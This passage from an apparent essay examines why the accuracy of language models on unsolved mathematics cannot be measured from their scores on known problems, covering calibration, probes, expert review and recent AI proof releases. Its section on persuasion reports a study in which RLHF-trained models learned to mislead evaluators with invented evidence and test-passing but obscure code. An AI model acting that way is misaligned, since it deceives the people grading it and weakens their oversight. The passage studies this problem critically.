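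The answer alone does not always show which of these happened. A model that answers 30 may have pictured a regular hexagon or lost count, and the reader has to check its working to find out which. Even the working may not reveal contamination, because a model can write out a derivation for an answer it has memorised.

### A known proof in a new setting

The hardest cases to classify are those in which someone applies a sound proof to something new. In 1847 the French mathematician Gabriel Lamé announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. He used complex numbers to split xⁿ + yⁿ into n factors, then applied a rule about whole numbers to those factors. The rule is that if several whole numbers have no common factors and their product is an nth power, each of them is an nth power.

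That step depends on the fact that a whole number breaks into primes in only one way. Joseph Liouville immediately objected that Lamé had not shown this for his new numbers, and Ernst Kummer had already shown that it sometimes fails for them. For prime values of n, unique factorization holds up to 19 and fails at 23, so anyone who checked only the small cases would have found nothing wrong.

A language model might likewise carry the proof of a theorem about whole numbers over to a less familiar number system. If each step still holds there, the new proof is sound, even if it looks like nothing in the training data. If a specialist could have worked it out by routine methods, the question was in-domain. If a step fails, the model has made an extrapolation error in the proof, but its conclusion may still be true. Fermat's Last Theorem is true, as Andrew Wiles showed in a proof published in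 1995, so Lamé would have answered correctly if asked only whether the theorem holds, despite his flawed proof.

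## Why success on known answers does not give the error rate on unknown ones

Suppose a language model solves 95 of 100 number theory problems from a textbook. It then answers 100 questions that no number theorist can answer. Its user might expect about five errors among the new answers, but three premises count against this:

1. To measure how often answers are wrong, people need a way of finding out the truth that does not depend on those answers.
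2. On beyond-expertise questions, people have little or no such access to the truth.
3. A model's accuracy on questions with known answers does not fix its accuracy on other questions.

If all three premises are true, nobody can measure the error rate on the 100 new answers, and the textbook score cannot replace that measurement. The argument is about what users can know, so it would be just as sound if 99 of the new answers were right. Each premise faces a good objection.

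### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

As Weyuker pointed out for software, people can catch some errors without knowing the right answer. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for estimating accuracy itself, called average thresholded confidence, which uses the probability that a model assigns to its own answer.

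Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions with known answers right. The user finds the confidence threshold that 800 of its answers exceed, say 0.7. The user then gives the model 1,000 new questions, with no answer key, and finds that 650 of the answers exceed 0.7. The user therefore estimates the model's accuracy on the new questions at 65 per cent.

Garg's group tested this on images and text that differed from the training data in several ways. For example, some images were digitally corrupted, and some inputs belonged to subgroups that the training data lacked. The estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

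This is an exception to the first premise, because the method needs no answers to the new questions. But it assumes that the threshold works equally well on both sets, and the group could confirm this only because they also had the right answers to the new questions. Someone with 1,000 open problems would have to show that the threshold works for those too, which takes right answers to at least some of them. The premise therefore has to be weakened. People can estimate an error rate without an answer key if they have already shown that the method works on relevantly similar cases.

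### Finding out the truth about some of the questions

The second premise is too strong where a computation or an experiment can settle a question beyond expert knowledge. Users could measure the model's error rate on the questions that people manage to settle and apply that rate to the rest.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 open questions, people settle 100 of them within a year, and 90 of the model's answers to those 100 turn out to be right. If the other 900 are similar, its error rate is about 10 per cent. But the 100 were presumably the easiest to settle, and they may also have been the easiest to answer. Unless we assume something about the other 900 answers, the overall error rate could be anything from 1 per cent, if they are all right, to 91 per cent, if they are all wrong.

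Researchers can estimate a model's accuracy on a full set of questions from a sample of 100 if they draw the sample at random and then find the correct answer to every question in it. If the model got 90 right, its accuracy on the full set would probably be between 83 and 94 per cent. Checking the sample is easy for factoring, where a computer can verify every answer, but it isn't feasible for open conjectures, because mathematicians can't settle them on demand.

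So the second premise holds for only some groups of questions. A model's error rate at factoring is weak evidence about its error rate on conjectures, which leads to the third premise.

### What has to stay the same

Under the third premise, a good record is still evidence of how a model will do on new problems. Employers hire engineers based on exam results, and a model that does well on old problems often does well on new ones. The premise is only that the record cannot establish the error rate on new problems without an assumption about what stays the same.

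People can sometimes justify assuming that a model's success on questions with known answers will carry over to questions without them. If a model multiplies numbers by writing a short program and running it, its success on six-digit numbers is good evidence about 60-digit numbers, because anyone can read the program and see that it works for both. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model answers an open conjecture.

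Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out mathematically what has to stay the same. They considered classifiers that give one of two answers, such as a filter that marks email as spam or not spam. The filter has learned from the mail of existing users and now has to sort the mail of a new user. They proved that

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + ½d + λ

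The term d measures the difference between the old and new mail. Take any two rules that the filter might have learned, and compare how often they disagree with each other on the old mail and on the new mail. The largest gap between those two frequencies, over all pairs of rules, is ½d. Estimating it takes only two piles of mail, without any information about which messages are spam, because it compares the rules with each other and not with the truth. (The full theorem adds an allowance for estimating d from limited samples.)

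The term λ is the lowest sum of error rates on old and new cases that any single rule could achieve. Calculating it requires the correct answers for the new cases.

For example, suppose the filter makes no mistakes for existing users and the new user receives the same mix of mail, so the first two terms are zero. Suppose also that newsletters make up 40 per cent of the mail, and only the new user considers them spam. The filter is then wrong about 40 per cent of the new user's mail, and collecting more unlabelled mail would not have revealed this. Any other rule would also misclassify each newsletter for either the existing users or the new one, so λ is 0.40.

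Ben-David's group expected this kind of disagreement to be small in practice, because people mostly agree about what is spam. The assumption is reasonable for email, and anyone who doubts it can check by asking the new user. For open questions, the assumption is that one way of answering works for both solved and unsolved questions, which is close to what the language model's user wanted to find out.

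The theorem applies to yes-or-no classifiers of limited complexity, so it does not bound the error of a language model that writes proofs. It also gives only an upper limit, and the true error may be much lower. But it separates d, which people can learn by collecting more questions, from λ, which they can learn only by getting answers.

### Two explanations for the same scans

Garg and colleagues proved a more general result. Suppose someone knows everything about the old cases, including the right answers, and everything about the new cases except the answers. They still cannot work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new cases without an assumption that determines how likely each answer is for each new case. That assumption would also be enough to identify the best possible classifier.

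Two possible worlds can agree on everything anyone has observed and still differ in the unseen answers. Garg's group illustrate this with a pair of bell curves, but a simpler example has the same structure.

A program reads chest scans and reports a disease whenever it finds a shadow. At one hospital, doctors have diagnosed 500 patients as sick and 500 as healthy. The scans show a shadow in 450 of the sick patients and 150 of the healthy ones. The program therefore misses the disease in 50 sick patients and wrongly reports it in 150 healthy ones, an error rate of 20 per cent. At a second hospital, 840 of 1,000 scans show a shadow, but doctors have not yet diagnosed anyone.

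Perhaps the disease is more common at the second hospital but looks the same on a scan. In that case 900 patients are sick and 100 are healthy, which would produce 810 + 30 = 840 shadows. The program is wrong for 90 of the sick patients and 30 of the healthy ones, or 12 per cent of all patients.

A shadow may instead be as good a sign of disease at the second hospital as it was at the first, where three-quarters of patients with a shadow and one-eighth of those without were sick. If the same proportions hold at the second hospital, the program is wrong about 210 of the 840 patients with a shadow and 20 of the 160 without, an error rate of 23 per cent.

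Both explanations fit every scan and every existing diagnosis. A method that gives the right error rate under one gives the wrong rate under the other. To tell which explanation is right, someone has to diagnose some of the new patients or find out by other means why shadows are more common. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method must also fail for some kinds of change.

In mathematics, only one of the two worlds is possible, because the Goldbach conjecture is either true or false regardless of what anyone assumes, but this does not help a user who cannot tell whether it is true.

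### A correction that was too optimistic

Statisticians have methods for adjusting a score when the questions change. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, tested a standard method on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. The old questions came from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems that the model had probably seen in training. The new questions were altered versions of those problems, with a simple set that changed surface details such as the numbers and a hard set that changed the reasoning required.

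The doubly robust correction gives extra weight to old problems that resemble the new ones and uses a second model to predict how GPT-4.1 will do on each new problem. In theory, the estimate is right if either the weights or the predictions are right. Lin's group had the answers to the altered problems, so they could check the estimates. The correction overestimated GPT-4.1's performance on both sets, and by more on the hard one.

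Lin and colleagues attribute this to omitted variables, meaning differences between the old and new problems that are missing from the numbers used to represent the text. When they represented the problems with older and smaller language models, MATH and the hard set looked almost the same. Estimates of the term d in Ben-David's bound can miss such differences too. Anyone can estimate d without answers, but the estimate will be small if the rules under comparison cannot detect the relevant difference.

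Their remedy is to add an allowance for the worst case:

worst-case loss = corrected estimate + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

Loss here is a penalty for wrong answers. Two of the numbers can be calculated from the data: σ, which reflects how badly the second model predicts the losses, and ν, which reflects how unevenly the correction has to weight the old problems. The other three describe the omitted variables, so they can't be calculated from the data. C_Y is how much these variables would add to the predictions, C_D is how much they would add to the weights, and ρ is how closely the two effects are correlated.

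For GPT-4.1, Lin's group found suitable values by raising the product of the three until the worst case matched the true performance, which required knowing the answers. When the answers are unknown, they suggest removing some known features and measuring how much worse the estimate gets. This gives a plausible range, but a difference nobody has thought of could matter more than any of the removed features.

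### The same check on fewer correct answers

Users often care less about a model's overall error rate than about the error rate among answers that pass a check. That rate can also be misleading when it is measured on known answers.

Suppose a check passes 80 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. Its precision, the share of passed answers that are correct, depends on the base rate b:

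precision = 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.1(1 − b))

For 1,000 answers this gives:

| Correct answers submitted | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 480 | 40 | 92% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 40 | 32 | 96 | 25% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

A user can rely on most of the answers that pass the check on textbook questions, where 60 per cent of all answers are correct. But on open questions, where perhaps 4 per cent are correct, three out of four passed answers are wrong. The check still passes the same share of correct answers and the same share of wrong answers, but at these percentages there are 960 wrong answers per 1,000 open questions, compared with 400 per 1,000 textbook questions.

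To reach 90 per cent precision at a base rate of 4 per cent, the check would have to pass no more than about one wrong answer in 270. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take a trial with about 800 wrong answers, even if the check rejected all of them.

There is a good reply to this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to recover the base rate from the share of answers that pass, using a formula from 1978. For the check above,

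share correct = (share passed − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10)

If 52 per cent of the answers pass, 60 per cent are correct, and if 12.8 per cent pass, 4 per cent are correct. The user does not need to know the base rate in advance. Lee's group simulated cases where the base rate in the human-labelled examples differed from that in the new answers. The correction remained accurate on average, while the other methods they compared did not.

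But the formula assumes that the check still passes 80 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. Lee and colleagues estimate those figures from examples that people have labelled, assuming that people can tell which answers are right. On open questions, wrong answers may be harder to recognise. If no answer were correct and the check passed 12.8 per cent of wrong answers instead of 10 per cent, the user would see the same pass rate of 12.8 per cent, and the formula would still give an estimate of 4 per cent correct.

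### Whether a model's confidence can replace an answer key

A model can also express confidence in each answer, in words or through the probabilities it assigns to its output. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. A user could then add up the confidence levels to estimate the number of correct answers without checking any of them.

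Good calibration alone does not help pick out the right answers. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time and always states 60 per cent confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no reason to prefer one answer to another.

Developers have to calibrate a model's confidence on questions with known answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90 per cent confidence and only 70 are right. The developers can then treat "90 per cent" as 70 per cent. To use this correction on open questions, they have to assume that 70 per cent of the model's "90 per cent" answers to those questions are also right. Garg and colleagues point out that deep networks calibrated on one source of data are generally not calibrated on another.

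Tests can also give developers a reason to build models that sound sure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that this behaviour persists because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

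Suppose two models can each reliably answer 600 of 1,000 questions. One responds "I don't know" to the other 400 and scores 600. The other guesses, gets 40 right and scores 640, but its score doesn't show that it also gave 360 wrong answers. If each wrong answer subtracted a point, the second model would score 280, and guessing would raise a model's expected score only when the guess was more likely right than wrong.

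Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks so that models are no longer penalised for admitting uncertainty. This could make models' confidence more informative on questions with known answers. On open questions, a grader would have to know which answers were wrong before penalising them.

Their paper also shows that some errors begin earlier, when a model learns from text. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model cannot work it out from other birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to be wrong about at least 20 per cent of birthdays after this stage, even if the text contains no errors. The answer to an open conjecture is also missing from the text, but it may follow from what the text does contain, so the birthday result gives no error rate for conjectures.

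### Answers that look the same when accuracy falls

If models' confidence fell on unfamiliar questions, it would still be useful as a warning. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested something close to this with 38 models and 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem came in two versions, one with an extra passage that looked relevant but did not affect the answer.

The passage reduced accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. The drop was hard to detect from the written answers. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the final answer followed from the stated reasoning in 86 per cent of responses without the passage and 85 per cent with it.

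Akimitsu also asked the models to rate each problem's difficulty without solving it. The passage reduced accuracy from 67 to 49 per cent in the quarter of cases that a model had rated easiest, and from 38 to 32 per cent in the quarter rated hardest. The drop was smaller in the hardest-rated cases partly because in 42 per cent of them the model had never solved the original problem, so its accuracy could not fall.

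Despite the preprint's title, the ratings measure difficulty, not confidence in an answer. The models rated the problems with the extra passage 0.18 points easier on a ten-point scale, but this could be chance (p = 0.071). The preprint's stronger finding is that accuracy can fall by a fifth while the answers remain just as coherent.

### Signals from inside the model

A network's internal numbers may contain information, missing from its stated confidence, about whether an answer is right. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from these numbers whether the answer is correct. They usually score such methods by the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

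Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide the most encouraging evidence in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one of their five tasks, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits. They first located the part of the network's internal state that determined the answer on familiar questions. To test a new question, they copied that part of the state it produced into the network while the network worked on questions it had already answered correctly. If the answers changed as the new state implied, the network was probably using the same method as before, and they predicted that its answer to the new question was right. They call this counterfactual simulation.

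Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign lowered the model's accuracy from 96 to 91 per cent. An ordinary probe's score fell from 0.96 to 0.63 and the best confidence score fell from 0.80 to 0.63, but the score for counterfactual simulation fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten tests with changed questions.

Those changes, such as typing errors or a different language, did not alter the task itself. The method also needs a description of how the model solves the task correctly, which Huang and colleagues took from earlier research. On familiar questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, the method did no better than confidence. They attributed this to having only a very incomplete description. No such description exists for an open conjecture. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024.

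Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tried the same approach on computer programs, with mixed results. Two models wrote programs and then judged whether they were correct. The researchers tested the programs to check these verdicts, and compared several ways of predicting whether a verdict was right.

On Qwen3-Coder, an ordinary probe's score fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when it was trained on one programming language and tested on another. The methods based on the part of the state that determines the verdict fell only to 0.73, while the score for the model's confidence stayed at 0.64. On the other model, gpt-oss-20b, the state-based methods had no significant advantage.

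Changing the kind of problem lowered the predictors' scores more. The group trained predictors on algorithmic puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries. For Qwen3-Coder, every trained predictor scored between 0.45 and 0.49, no better than guessing, while confidence scored 0.55. In the other direction, the methods based on the located part of the state scored about 0.69, about the same as confidence at 0.67.

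Predicting whether the program itself was correct worked better. Predictors trained on the puzzles scored 0.58 to 0.66 on the practical tasks, about as well as predictors trained on those tasks. But Campos and colleagues found that much of this success came from recognising which problems a model tends to fail. When the language changed and the predictors had to rank different programs for the same problem, they scored only 0.58 to 0.64.

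A signal that tracks how hard a problem is could help a user decide which answers need the most checking. It would be much less useful to someone with 100 attempted proofs of the Goldbach conjecture, because every attempt is at the same problem. Even a good ranking of the proofs would not show how many are right, since the top-ranked one may still be wrong.

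## Why expert reviewers miss these errors

If no answer key exists and the model's confidence can't be used to tell good proofs from bad ones, somebody has to read them. A mathematician who checks the twelve-page Goldbach argument line by line can find a false step without knowing whether the conjecture is true. But this can take days, so reviewers usually look for signs of trouble they learned from proofs written by people, and spend their time where they find them.

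### Signs of trouble in a proof

Clumsy writing is a useful warning in human proofs, because someone who misuses basic terms has often misunderstood the mathematics too. Suppose 60 per cent of wrong human proofs are clumsily written, compared with 20 per cent of correct ones. Clean writing is twice as likely in a correct proof as in a wrong one (80 per cent against 40), so a reviewer who starts at even odds should put the probability that a cleanly written proof is correct at 67 per cent. If 98 per cent of both correct and wrong machine-written proofs are clean, the reviewer's estimate for a clean one should stay at 50 per cent.

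Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2006, says that flawed machine-written proofs often look perfect on the surface. In The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, he describes the errors as "really subtle and then when you spot them, they're really stupid", and adds that no human would have made them. Experienced reviewers can miss these errors because they first check for mistakes that people tend to make, such as dividing by a quantity that might be zero.

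Correct machine-written proofs can also be unpleasant to read. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes an AI solution to an open problem they had posed. It was superficially well written, but it introduced a lot of notation and gave little intuition. It read as if the writer had kept going long after most people would have looked for something simpler. This style might suggest confusion in a human proof.

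Reviewers also use an author's emphasis to guess where a proof is weakest, because people tend to write most about the step that gave them most trouble. In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, a 2026 keynote at Stanford, Tao said that AI proofs devote a lot of space to routine steps and tuck the new and interesting parts away in one subsection. His example is a correct proof of about ten pages, written by a GPT model, for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One of its key lemmas is exactly Mertens's theorem, a standard result about prime numbers. A human author would have cited the theorem by name, but this proof never names it and proves the lemma as if it were a central part of the argument.

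That habit only wasted the reader's time because the proof was correct, but in a wrong proof it can hide the error. The Goldbach argument, for example, might spend eleven pages on well-known facts and one sentence on the step that fails. The referees of First Proof, the test on research mathematics, found that models glossed over the hardest steps.

An author's record helps reviewers judge a proof because mathematicians who have been careful before are likely to have been careful again, and they lose reputation if they are wrong. Tao points out that mathematical collaboration needs a lot of trust, since one wrong step can invalidate a whole proof. A model has no reputation to lose, and the person who submits its proof may not have read it closely. Tao describes a typical post from a website that collects Erdős's problems. The poster had used a GPT model many times, had run several AI checks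 on the draft, and had no time to verify every detail. About 20 such drafts were waiting for someone to check them.

Finally, a reviewer can ask whether a proof would also prove something false. If an argument for Goldbach's conjecture would still work using only the primes that end in 1, it must be wrong, because two such primes always add up to a number ending in 2 and so can't produce every even number. This test still works on machine-written proofs, but it catches fewer errors in subjects where little is known, because there are fewer known results for a false step to contradict.

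Reviewers who reject results because they are surprising can also reject correct ones. In 1946 Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs of points, among n points in the plane, can be exactly one unit apart. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) recounts that people expected grid-based arrangements to be essentially the best possible. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a family of arrangements with more of these pairs.

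### How persuasive answers affect readers

Training can make wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), further training in which people score the model's answers. The study gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct, and compared their verdicts with the known right answers.

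After the training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by about 18 points on programming problems. The models had not become better at either task. Some of the wrong answers to the reading questions now cited invented or selectively chosen evidence. Some of the wrong programs were harder to read but passed the tests the evaluators had written.

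This is overfitting to a grader, because raters who can't tell a right answer from one that only seems right reward both equally. The experiment used small, now outdated models, and the readers had little time.

Longer explanations can have a similar effect without any change in the model. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People's estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, but this works only where that confidence is informative.

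Neither experiment had specialists referee proofs. But the scientists in Martin-Boyle's study were specialists, and even they tended to miss subtle fabrications without a list of errors to look for.

### Google DeepMind's study of 700 open problems

The best evidence on what experts find when they do read the answers comes from *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model, 700 problems marked "open" in mathematician Thomas Bloom's Erdős database. Aletheia writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, checks it and revises it (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*).

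The AI checking narrowed the field to 212 answers. Human experts then assessed those for correctness and novelty, and reached a definite grade on 200:

| Experts' grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but only for a reading nobody intended | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the question as meant | 13 | 6.5% |

The experts therefore judged 63 answers (31.5 per cent) technically correct. The precision of the AI check was 6.5 per cent if an answer must also address the intended question. Its recall is unknown because the experts didn't grade the answers it rejected. For the same reason, 13 out of 700 is not the rate at which Aletheia wrote correct proofs.

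A proof can be valid and still useless. Suppose, for example, that someone asks for whole numbers x, y and z with x³ + y³ = z³ and forgets to say that they must be positive. Then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a correct answer, and a reviewer who looks only for false steps will pass it. To reject it, the reviewer has to know that the question is about Fermat's Last Theorem and that allowing zero makes the equation trivial to solve.

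One of Aletheia's answers shows how hard this can be to notice. In Problem 75, the task is to find a graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some of them. The graph must need ℵ₁ colours (ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity) if joined points must differ in colour, yet every large finite piece of it must contain many points with no lines between them. The database also included a strengthened version, but left out the condition limiting the graph to ℵ₁ points. Aletheia answered that version with a graph that has more points than the correct version allows. Feng and colleagues note that a 1982 paper by Erdős and two co-authors, which the answer did not cite, already essentially contained the solution.

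The answer also contained two errors. One was a reference to a nonexistent result, which anyone could have caught by looking it up, but it came in a side remark that the proof did not depend on. The other was an invalid step in the middle of the argument. The researchers repaired it by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute. A reviewer who judged the proof by its references would have caught the first error but could have missed the second, which was more serious.

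Aletheia's argument for the original version of Problem 75 used a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. Experts already knew that the solution follows almost immediately from this theorem. The argument also used a double exponential, a function that grows far faster than the proof needed. Feng and colleagues comment that AI-generated proofs are often needlessly complicated compared with human ones.

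Most of the 13 problems with meaningful answers turned out to have been solved already. The paper's abstract lists eight solutions as already in the literature and five as apparently new, while its detailed classification lists nine and four. Liu also counts four new solutions. Within a week of first posting the paper, Feng's group reclassified Problem 935 as an independent rediscovery, a result that Aletheia found on its own but a person had found before.

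Those eight or nine problems seemed to lie beyond expert knowledge but were in-domain. Feng and colleagues conclude that they had stayed "open" because they were obscure rather than difficult. They also warn that contamination can lead to "subconscious plagiarism", where the model reproduces a solution without citing it. A reviewer therefore has to search the literature as well as check the proof.

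The experts in this study did their job well, rejecting 137 flawed answers that the AI check had passed and noticing when a valid proof answered the wrong question. But their project was set up to grade 212 answers, which gave them time that most reviewers don't have. The figures are also for an agent from the start of 2026, and models have since solved much harder problems.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

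On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Liu, they form 372 families of related results and came from about 4,000 attempted problems. They are credited only to "OpenAI". About half were unverified when they appeared. Many of the others came with proofs in Lean, and OpenAI said that results without a Lean proof could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026).

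A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length one in every direction, and one of the larger claims is that such a set in four-dimensional space must itself have the full four dimensions. Another is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. Liu writes that many of the results, if correct, would be publishable in top journals and would be milestones in their fields.

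Within days, OpenAI had revised 14 manuscripts and withdrawn three others over a single sign error, which suggests that those three shared the faulty step. Related manuscripts are therefore not independent evidence for one another, and a reviewer who approves a step in one may be approving it in several.

The 17 withdrawals and revisions amount to 2.4 per cent of the manuscripts, but the error rate may be different, because some revisions may have been minor and there may be other errors that nobody has read far enough to find. Liu reports that OSVerify, an AI proof checker he presents as one of "our systems", found mistakes in 11 of the preprints. He has an interest in its success, and his figure does not give an error rate either, because he does not say how many preprints OSVerify examined.

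These errors are harder to find than errors in a first draft because the model's output is filtered before reviewers see it. A model that attempts thousands of problems will produce many bad arguments, and any internal check that works at all removes the obvious ones first. The flawed manuscripts that reach a reviewer are therefore mostly ones whose errors the check missed. If people tend to miss the same errors as the check, they will do worse on these manuscripts than on a random sample of the model's proofs.

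Mathematicians disagreed about work of this kind before the manuscripts appeared. Liu describes a range of opinion from total opposition, which M. Weinreich argued for in August 2026, to the promotion of AI mathematics with no human involvement. Many people in between want AI used openly and responsibly. Liu is enthusiastic about the tools but asks users not to produce piles of "AI slop" in fields they don't understand. A contributor to *Mathematics and AI*, published by the University of Oxford, complains that so many new results are appearing that people find it hard to catch up and make sense of them. This complaint applies even if every proof is correct.

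### How much experts can read

Kallel, a consultant, and El Louadi, who works at a management institute in Tunis, treat the problem as one of supply. If B is the budget for producing results and g is the cost of each, then

results produced ≤ B/g

If H is the number of hours that qualified experts can spend reviewing and a is the number of hours needed to judge one result, then

results reviewed ≤ H/a

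Better models lower g, but H depends on how many people understand the subject. Kallel and El Louadi cite a cost of less than $2,000 per problem for ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. At $2,000 each, a million dollars pays for 500 results. If the specialists in a field can spare a total of 400 hours a month and each result takes 20 hours to review, they can review 20 a month. They would need more than two years to review all 500, even if no more arrived.

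The two authors compare OpenAI's August results with the unit-distance result from May. Mathematicians including Noga Alon and Timothy Gowers read the May argument before it was announced. On the day of the announcement, they posted a shorter version that they had checked themselves and that traced the main ideas to earlier work. The August results came with computer-checked proofs, but according to OpenAI's own records, AI agents did the review. Four weeks later, people were still arguing about one of the results, a claimed counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes.

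The formal statement of that result is only 223 lines long, and the right reader could read it in an afternoon. But confirming that it matches what Connes meant requires a specialist in von Neumann algebras (the subject of the conjecture) who is fluent in Lean and willing to spend days on another organisation's claim. Kallel and El Louadi attribute the different outcomes to the supply of such readers. Their explanation is plausible but unproven, because there are only two cases and they also differ in subject and difficulty.

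Tao points out that credit also goes to whoever produces a proof first, so there is less reason to check and explain it afterwards. He expects human referees to keep up with only the most important results. His test for whether a problem has been solved is whether someone can give a talk about the proof and answer questions from the audience, so a correct proof alone is not enough.

Some proofs are too long for the usual review process. A proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei, reportedly runs to 1,147 pages. A referee who checked ten pages a day would need 115 working days. The proof is still unreleased, so referees can't start checking it.

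Liu reports that in November 2026 L. Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the AI model Claude. He released it as a Lean file of about 17 million lines with a short explanatory note. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read the file. A computer can check the steps, but a referee who wants to understand why the hypothesis is true has only the note. On the same day, Alpöge and T. Buckmaster posted a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. They did not release its numerical part, so reviewers cannot yet finish checking the proof.

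### Experts also pass wrong human proofs

Mathematicians accepted wrong proofs long before language models existed. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in 1993, also contained a serious error. Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* recounts that a reviewer spotted it and Wiles spent another year fixing it. If human review is this fallible, perhaps machine-written proofs deserve no more suspicion than human ones.

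We can't compare error rates fairly without knowing how many human proofs are wrong when submitted, and journals don't publish that figure. Estimates for machine-written proofs vary widely. *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, from the University of Washington, reports that perhaps three-quarters are correct in the experience of researchers who use the tools. In Feng's study, fewer than a third of the answers were correct even after the AI check. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because the researchers used models to help with their own work, while Aletheia attempted every problem on a list.

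When a smaller share of submissions is correct, more of what an equally good reviewer accepts is wrong. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90 per cent of good proofs and 5 per cent of bad ones. Given 200 human proofs, 160 of them good, the reviewer accepts 144 good proofs and 2 bad ones. If the same reviewer judges the 200 graded answers from Feng's study, and only the 13 meaningful ones count as good, the reviewer accepts about 12 good answers and 9 bad ones, so nearly half of the accepted answers are bad.

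The amount of attention per proof also differs. Wiles had one manuscript on a famous problem, and several specialists were eager to read it. Nick Katz, one of the referees, spent weeks working through his part and sending Wiles questions, and the error emerged when Wiles could not answer one of them. Even at 20 hours each, refereeing OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would take 14,440 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. A referee can question a model too, but the reply may be another fluent argument that needs checking.

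The objection is right that machine-written proofs don't have to be perfect to be worth reading. A model that is correct three-quarters of the time can be extremely useful to an expert, and according to the University of Washington page, researchers can often correct a wrong proof by going back and forth with the model. To do that, they must first identify the errors.

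## Formal proofs and other answers a computer can check

Experts have too little time to read every machine-written proof, but a computer can do some of the checking. The simplest cases are problems whose answers a computer can check as soon as it receives them, such as factoring a large number.

### Hard to find, easy to check

It is possible to join some pairs of five points with lines so that no three points are all joined to one another and no three are all unjoined. The sides of a pentagon do this, because each of the ten sets of three corners contains one or two lines. The pentagon is a certificate, an object that a computer (or here a patient reader) can check with little work.

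For the same question about sets of five points instead of three, the largest solution anyone has found has 42 points. A program can check all 850,668 sets of five in about a second. Finding the solution was much harder, because there are 2⁸⁶¹ ways to draw lines between 42 points, a number with 260 digits.

Nobody knows whether a drawing with 43 points exists. If somebody finds one, a computer can confirm it immediately, whether it came from a mathematician, a language model or a lucky guess. But if no such drawing exists, there is no example to check, and even a million failed searches would not prove that there isn't one.

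In the version with sets of three, six points are too many to avoid both a joined set and an unjoined set. Any point is joined to at least three of the other five, or unjoined to at least three. If it is joined to three and two of those are joined to each other, those two form a joined set with the original point. If no two of the three are joined, the three form an unjoined set. The same reasoning works with "joined" and "unjoined" swapped. This answer has no object to test, so checking it means following a proof.

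### Two tests built on checkable answers

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved problems whose answers are harder to find than to check. A model answers each one with a short program that produces an object or a formula.

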